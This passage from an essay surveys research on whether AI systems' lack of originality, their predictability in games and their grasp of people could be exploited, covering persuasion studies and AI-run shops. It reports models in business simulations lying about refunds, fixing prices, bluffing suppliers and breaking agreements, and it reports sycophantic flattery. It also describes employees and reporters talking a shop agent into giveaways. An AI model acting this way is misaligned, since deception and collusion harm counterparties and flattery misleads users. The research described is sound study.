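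Even if many of the October results turn out to be wrong, the claim that machines can only repeat what people already know is no longer plausible. The evidence is thinnest for Boden's third kind of creativity. In nearly all these cases, people chose the game or the problem and the machine found an answer. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, suggests in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that mathematicians may now spend more time choosing research directions and creating new techniques and definitions. That division of labour could reflect a limit of the models, or just what people have asked them to do so far.

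### Where the ideas are weak or repetitive

The results are less encouraging for open-ended research. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues asked specialists in language technology to rate research proposals without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The specialists rated the model's proposals more novel. In a follow-up a year later, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned proposal, and other experts judged the finished projects. Scores for the AI proposals fell further than scores for the human ones on every measure, and the AI's lead disappeared. Apparently many of the model's ideas were novel on paper but worked less well in practice.

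The models in those studies are now old, but a more recent test also had a mixed result. In two case studies from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' versions. Two cases can't show much about how often this happens, but they suggest that deciding what is worth showing, and how to show it convincingly, was harder for the agents than building the experiments.

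Models also repeat themselves and each other. When Si and colleagues had a model produce 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. In *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest to a weaver. Any one of these answers might please the person who asked for it, because the lack of originality appears only when someone reads hundreds of them together.

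Some of this sameness comes from the later stages of training. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and give answers people like. In a small contest, human judges found the base model's poems the most original. The further training seemed to make poems more pleasant but less original. It also made the models more likely to pick 7 when asked for a random number from 0 to 10.

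Press and Golubev tested whether language models could find the idea behind a strong chess move. They showed each model positions that followed from the best move and from a weaker one, and asked it for a rule that distinguished the two sets. They then tried the rule on new positions, including some that looked similar but had lost the advantage. A good rule would describe something general, such as a trapped bishop. Most of the models' rules picked out trivial details, such as a queen on a particular square, and the best of eight models averaged only 17%. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models in the test, scored 3%, but its score rose to 30% when the researchers had it propose rules repeatedly and keep those that worked across a large set of positions. So the models could produce better concepts than their first attempts suggested, as long as those concepts were tested.

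### How a lack of originality could help an opponent

A lack of creativity is exploitable only if an opponent can gain something from it. A novelist whose plots are all alike may sell fewer books, for example, but nobody can use that to take her money.

An opponent might gain by thinking of something the system has missed. Lee Sedol did this with move 78 in the fourth game of his match against AlphaGo. The program had given the move an extremely low probability, and it then made a series of mistakes. Lee won that game but lost the next one, so the surprise didn't give him a method he could repeat. Systems that discover moves and proofs unknown to experts are making it harder for people to find ideas a system hasn't already considered, which reduces what this approach can achieve.

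An opponent might also gain by predicting what the system will do. This seems the more promising approach against language models, given how often they repeat themselves. But an unoriginal system isn't necessarily predictable. Someone who chooses moves by rolling a die has no original ideas, yet nobody can predict their moves. Turing described a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. An original system can also be predictable, since a fixed copy of a program that plays a brilliant new move may play it again whenever the position recurs.

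Being predictable does not always make a system exploitable. Anyone can predict that a perfect tic-tac-toe player will block a line of two, but this doesn't help them win. Prediction helps an opponent when the predicted action is a mistake, or when any fixed choice can be countered, as in rock-paper-scissors. A few everyday situations resemble rock-paper-scissors in this way. If a tax office always audits the largest claims, for example, dishonest people learn to make medium-sized ones.

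### How predictable language models are

Early experiments found that language models weren't good at behaving randomly, even though they make choices by sampling from a list of probabilities. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024), a model correctly explained that the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time, but when asked to play, it had a 48.4% chance of choosing scissors.

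West and Potts measured how much an opponent can exploit such habits. They had versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that had access to the model's probabilities for each next move and chose the best reply. A player that chose every move with equal probability would have broken even on average. The larger base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's own instruction-trained version won 17% and lost 67%. That version was almost completely predictable in some rounds. Among the instruction-trained versions, the larger models didn't consistently do better than the smaller ones.

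West and Potts provide some of the best evidence so far for the compensation claim. Across the models they tested, higher scores on a popular set of benchmarks tended to go with worse performance on tasks that require unpredictability. The same training that made the models more useful also seems to have made them easier to predict. However, the opponent could read the model's probabilities, which people playing against a chatbot normally can't do.

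*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) used much simpler opponents: two programs that each followed a fixed rule based on the previous round's result, in a variant of rock-paper-scissors with uneven payoffs. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, beat one program by an average of 4.5 wins, more than twice the human margin. They lost to the other by an average of 6.4 wins, whereas people beat it by about the same amount. DeepSeek-R1 lost by 20, which accounts for about half of the models' average loss. The second program's rule wasn't designed to exploit anyone, but it happened to do well against the models' habits, and the models failed to detect it and adjust.

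All of these models are old by now. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models that were current in late 2026, using a game called asymmetric matching pennies. One player, Row, wants to match the other's choice, and the other player, Column, wants to avoid a match. In one version, the prizes are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
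| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

The $80 prize makes Top tempting, but Row should still choose it exactly half the time. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column's average winnings are

- from Left: 10p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 10p
- from Right: 20p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 10p

Column's two choices have equal expected payoffs only when p is one half, and Column then gets $15 either way. For any other p, one of the choices is worth more than $15. If Row always plays Top, Column can play Right every time and collect $20, a third more. The $80 doesn't appear in the calculation because it is Row's payoff. It affects only how Column should play, which is to choose Left one time in eight.

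When they could reason before answering, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of their replies in games with a prize this large. People chose it 96% of the time in an earlier experiment. In many replies, the models worked out the correct mixture but then argued for one action anyway. In one, the model noted that it should be tossing a coin, but chose Top because it had to pick something.

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number and calculated how much an opponent could gain by studying half of a model's replies and playing the best response against the other half. The table gives the gain as a percentage of what Column or Row would earn if both sides played correctly, averaged over all versions of the game.

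| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% |

With the tool, the gains against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. The other models remained exploitable, mainly because they didn't always use the tool or didn't produce the right mixture with it. Gemma 4 asked for a random number in only 7% of the decisions where the large prize mattered. In a separate task, Foster told the models what probabilities to use. All six then used the tool almost every time and came very close to the right frequencies.

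Showing the models a record of their earlier choices did not work as well as giving them the tool. When asked to choose each of two options half the time, five of the six models switched options from one decision to the next 80 to 99% of the time. They chose each option about equally often, but an opponent who had seen one choice could usually guess the next.

This is an exploitable weakness, and like other flaws in a model's weights, it may affect every copy. But Foster tested mostly smaller, cheaper models rather than their developers' most capable ones. Foster also calculated the opponent's gains from recorded replies, and didn't test whether people or programs would learn to make those gains in live play.

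Longer games might help a model or hurt it. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that in a game that repeats forever, agents that keep updating their beliefs about an opponent and learn to respond well will eventually settle into equilibrium play. An opponent could still win a great deal before that happens. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' internal activity often contains useful information about an opponent's strategy, but the models don't act on it reliably. Over long interactions they can also react less and less to new evidence, which a patient opponent might exploit.

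Predictability is unusually easy to fix, since any agent that can run a line of code can generate random numbers. The weaker models lacked the judgment to see that they needed to. A superintelligence would presumably recognise such situations, because the theory is nearly a century old and present models can already state it. People who hoped to win a contest of prediction would also have to hide their own habits. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, 36 of 90 human players let the result of one round influence their next move, as did models in 63 of 126 runs. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that language models could predict an opponent's next move without any training for the game, and that larger models did it better.

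## Whether machines fail to understand people, and whether that can be exploited

"Understanding people" can mean at least four things, and an opponent could exploit the lack of only some of them. Predicting someone's next move in rock-paper-scissors takes very little knowledge of people. Critics who say that an AI could never understand love mean something deeper, and in films the heroes often win because the AI lacks this deeper understanding.

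### Predicting, explaining, sharing and caring

A person can predict what others will do, explain why they do it, share their feelings, or care what happens to them. These usually go together in humans, but not always. New parents can care deeply about a crying baby without knowing what it wants, and a pickpocket can predict where a tourist will look without caring about her.

A system that couldn't predict people would be easy to exploit. A negotiator who can't tell when a seller is bluffing will overpay, and the seller can bluff again.

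Explanations matter most when circumstances change. Suppose a guard knows that the staff always leave by the side door at five, but not that they do it to catch a bus. His predictions will fail when the timetable changes, and a thief who knows about the bus can exploit the mistake. Similarly, a system that predicted people only from familiar patterns would be vulnerable to anyone who could put it in an unfamiliar situation.

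If an AI system doesn't share people's feelings, an opponent can exploit this only if it makes the system worse at predicting or explaining people. A system's failure to care about people is even harder to exploit. Caring often makes someone exploitable, since a kidnapper can demand a ransom only from somebody who wants the victim back.

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that love and guilt keep people honest even when they would gain by cheating, and that others look for partners who visibly have such feelings. Perhaps nobody would trust a machine known to lack them. That would be a serious handicap for an AI that needed people's cooperation, but only if people noticed that the feelings were missing.

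### Whether knowing what people want requires feeling

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine can know what people want without caring, and they worry that a highly capable AI wouldn't care. They think an AI that was good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators had meant. They therefore reject the idea that AIs might blindly carry out their instructions until everyone was dead, never realising that people would have objected.

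They also suggest why people find this hard to accept. Humans predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works well for similar minds but badly for other kinds. This is why old science fiction magazine covers showed insect-like aliens carrying off beautiful women. People who rely on their own feelings to understand others may assume there is no other way to do it.

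Yudkowsky and Soares use chess as their main counterexample. A promising young player who lost all desire to win would probably stop improving, but Deep Blue played at Kasparov's level without ever having that desire. They compare the mistake of assuming a machine needs it to expecting a robotic arm to fail because it has no blood.

The example proves that a machine can do without something humans need in a game with fixed rules, but social life may be different. Hanne De Jaegher, a philosopher of cognitive science, makes the strongest case for this in *Loving and Knowing* (2019). She argues that the most sophisticated human knowledge lies in how people engage with each other rather than in mathematics or planning. She compares knowing someone to loving them, because both are relationships between particular people who affect each other. In earlier work with Ezequiel Di Paolo, she had argued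 that people who interact create meaning that none of them could create alone.

A 1985 experiment by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen supports this picture. Two-month-old babies interacted happily with their mothers over a live video link, but became unsettled when they saw a recording of the same mother, whose expressions no longer responded to theirs. The babies were sensitive to whether their mother was responding to them, years before they could have answered a question about what someone believed.

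If De Jaegher is right, a system that has only read about love doesn't understand it in the fullest sense, but it may still predict people in love very well. James Blair and colleagues found in 1996 that psychopathic prisoners did as well as other prisoners on a test about the thoughts and intentions of characters in stories, although psychopaths typically have little empathy or remorse. Those prisoners had human bodies and upbringings, so we can't infer from the result whether a machine can predict people without either. But language models learn from a huge amount of writing by people who had both.

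The missing part matters to an opponent only if it leads a machine to make mistakes about people that a person would avoid. Psychologists have tests for such mistakes.

### The false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The best-known test of it involves a false belief. In one version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. Children are then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. Knowing where the marble is isn't enough to pass. Most three-year-olds say the box, and most five-year-olds get it right.

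In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that a version of GPT-3 had solved 93% of such problems, about as many as a nine-year-old. Tomer Ullman of Harvard soon found that small changes to the problems made the same model fail. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, or said that Sam couldn't read, the model still predicted that she would expect chocolate.

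Kosinski then made his test stricter. In the version he published in 2024, each of 40 problems came in eight forms, including some in which the character knew the truth, and a model got credit for a problem only if it answered all sixteen questions about it correctly. The model that had scored 93% now scored 20%. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. That is better than it sounds, since a model with an independent 98% chance of answering each question correctly would solve only about 72% of the problems.

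*Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (James Strachan and colleagues, 2024) used a wider set of tests and compared the models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but struggled to recognise a faux pas. In one story, a woman tells a friend that her curtains are horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. When asked whether the woman knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that it couldn't tell from the story. When asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know, it did very well. So GPT-4 could apparently infer what the woman knew, but tended not to commit to an answer.

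### Harder tests

Models can also identify what somebody knows and then fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Yuling Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with short stories. In one, Mary takes a sealed can of mouldy crisps to the checkout. GPT-4o almost always recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould. But when asked what the character would do next, such as pay for the can or complain about it, it was right only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. When asked whether the character had behaved reasonably, it was right 15.3% of the time, because it judged people as if they knew what the reader knew.

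An opponent would look for an error that regular. It was also easy to fix, since the model's scores rose to 93.5% and 94.7% when the researchers reminded it of its earlier answer and prompted it to think about what the character knew.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) tests models in a word game. One player gives hints that a teammate must decode without an eavesdropper doing so too, so the player has to keep track of what each of them knows. The models played worse than people and simple programs that matched words by meaning. On versions of classic psychology experiments set within the game, models trained to reason at length did worse than some older models.

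Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) asked people and OpenAI's o1-preview to persuade someone to choose a particular policy by deciding which facts to reveal. The right facts depended on what the listener already knew and valued. People succeeded 11 percentage points more often than the model when the persuaders had to find this out for themselves, but the model did better than people when the researchers provided the information. The model could plan what to say, but often didn't ask questions to find out what the listener cared about.

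The listener in that experiment was a program that responded only to relevant facts. In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore and colleagues tried the task with human listeners. The models' failure to ask the right questions did not stop them from being more persuasive than human persuaders, even when they had to find out the listener's views for themselves.

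### Passing as human

Turing proposed testing machines by having a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine, then decide which was which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 284 people, about half of them students and half paid online participants. Each judge talked to a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes.

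Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human, instead of the real person, in 73% of its games, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. Researchers had told both models to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that role, their rates fell to 36% and 38%. The models could imitate a person very well, but much of their success depended on researchers trying several roles and finding one that worked.

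Half of the judges' conversations touched on opinions, emotions, humour or experiences, and many judges relied on a gut feeling. Yet questions about human experience were among the least effective at exposing the machine. The judges who did best said something strange to see how the other side would react, or used tricks known to disrupt chatbots. The machines did have a weakness that a well-informed opponent could exploit, but it wasn't the poor understanding of human experience that people usually expect.

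The games lasted only five minutes, and the judges were not experts. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, passed as the human in 23% of its games, which suggests that some judges were easy to fool. But the judges correctly identified ELIZA as the machine far more often than GPT-4.5.

### Out-persuading champions and canvassers

Persuasion is a harder test, because the machine has to change what people think or do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

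The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI still won by 4.1 points. It normally replied in under a second with nearly 300 words, and it lost its lead only when the researchers made it match the debaters' length and pace, with about 50 words per message and a minute and a half between messages.

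The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners mostly could not tell when claims were false. The AI's lead therefore seems to have come from how much information it supplied, not from special insight into the listener. But it still matched the coached champions without that advantage, so it had no obvious deficit in understanding people that they could exploit.

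Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence. Donors also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, although nothing in the experiment suggests that it felt anything.

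Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The stakes were small, and all the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so a friend or a canvasser on the doorstep might be more persuasive.

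### A shopkeeper that couldn't say no

People have had more success when they tried to persuade the machine. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and many enjoyed trying to make Claudius misbehave.

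The first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, got it to lower prices it had already quoted, and received some items free, including a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it gave staff a 25% discount when almost all its customers were staff, it praised the question and said it would end the discounts. Within days it was offering them again. It did refuse when employees tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances.

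Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests like those for discounts. Some of its other failures had nothing to do with pleasing people. It told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks it could have bought for $15.

A second phase used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, with better tools and a rule that the model check costs before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as a manager. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Since the manager ran on the same model, it had many of the same blind spots.

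The system now served ordinary customers competently, but people who set out to trick it still could. One employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the manager. The model accepted the claim and soon announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try the system. The reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

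### Whether newer models are harder to cheat

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulated vending business that runs for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the current version includes suppliers that try to take advantage of the model. A year after a Claude model had been giving away tungsten cubes, Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, earned far more than its rivals in the simulation. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that it did so partly by avoiding refunds and coordinating prices with competitors.

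According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all lied about paying refunds and formed price cartels. Opus 4.8 gave up most of this behaviour, fixed prices less often, and earned less. A post collected on Backlist attributes the drop in earnings partly to weak resistance to adversarial agents. Memory problems may also have contributed. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 wrote so much reasoning that it had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and it may have lost track of useful details.

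Later models behaved ruthlessly again. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. In August, Vending Times (2026) reported on a contest among three models. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

A bluff about a rival's price works only if the supplier believes it, so a model that uses one well has some grasp of what others will believe. From Claudius to Opus 5, it is more likely that the models became better at business in general, while changes in training and instructions affected how far they would go to win. A steady growth in understanding would not easily explain the retreat in between. But the opponents in these simulations are other AI systems, so we don't know how Opus 5 would do against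 a group of human customers trying to get tungsten for free.

Andon Labs' newest shop doesn't settle this question either. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop that a Claude agent runs with $100,000 and two human employees. The shop was still losing money in September, but according to Slashdot's headline it also had no customers and nothing useful to sell, so it could have lost money without anyone cheating it.

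### Agents that bargain with each other

Bargaining exposes a weakness more directly, because one side's loss is the other's gain. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. In the real market, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which Claude Opus 4.5 represented some employees and the smaller Haiku 4.5 represented others.

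Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs, and of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The owner of an exploitable agent may therefore have no reason to replace it. But this was a friendly market among colleagues, and Anthropic didn't test how either model would cope with someone trying to cheat it.

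Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) found a cruder flaw in AI agents that shopped on behalf of customers in a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace*. The agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, so answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as making a better offer. Any seller could exploit this repeatedly at almost no cost, though it reflects a failure to compare offers more than a failure to understand people.

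### Training to please

Claudius's generosity resembles what researchers call sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. *SycEval* (2025) tested three leading models on mathematical and medical questions and then had a user disagree with them. In about 15% of cases, the objection led a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Chatbots' flattery is more likely to come from their training than from a failure to understand people. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and people like agreement. A model also can't flatter someone without picking up on what he wants to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people, and the models trained to predict their ratings, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. In a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, eleven models endorsed users' actions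 about 50% more often than other people did, and users rated the flattering answers as better.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions. It later reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5 on its own test. Developers can reduce sycophancy when they try to, but a company that wants satisfied customers has a reason not to remove it entirely.

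Some of the shop's losses do look like failures to understand people. A shopkeeper who accepts an unsupported claim about a vote seems not to have considered why someone might lie. Researchers could test this by asking a model whether a customer is probably telling the truth, then seeing whether it gives him the discount. If it spotted the lie and still gave the discount, the problem would be its eagerness to please rather than a failure to understand.

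Eagerness to please is an exploitable weakness in an AI shopkeeper that is supposed to make a profit, but it would be unreliable against a hostile AI, which would have no reason of its own to keep its opponents happy. A hostile AI might still keep the habit from its training, just as KataGo kept misjudging rings of stones long after its training had included many of them. But an opponent would have to hope that the AI hadn't noticed the habit, even though the AI would have lost something each time it showed.
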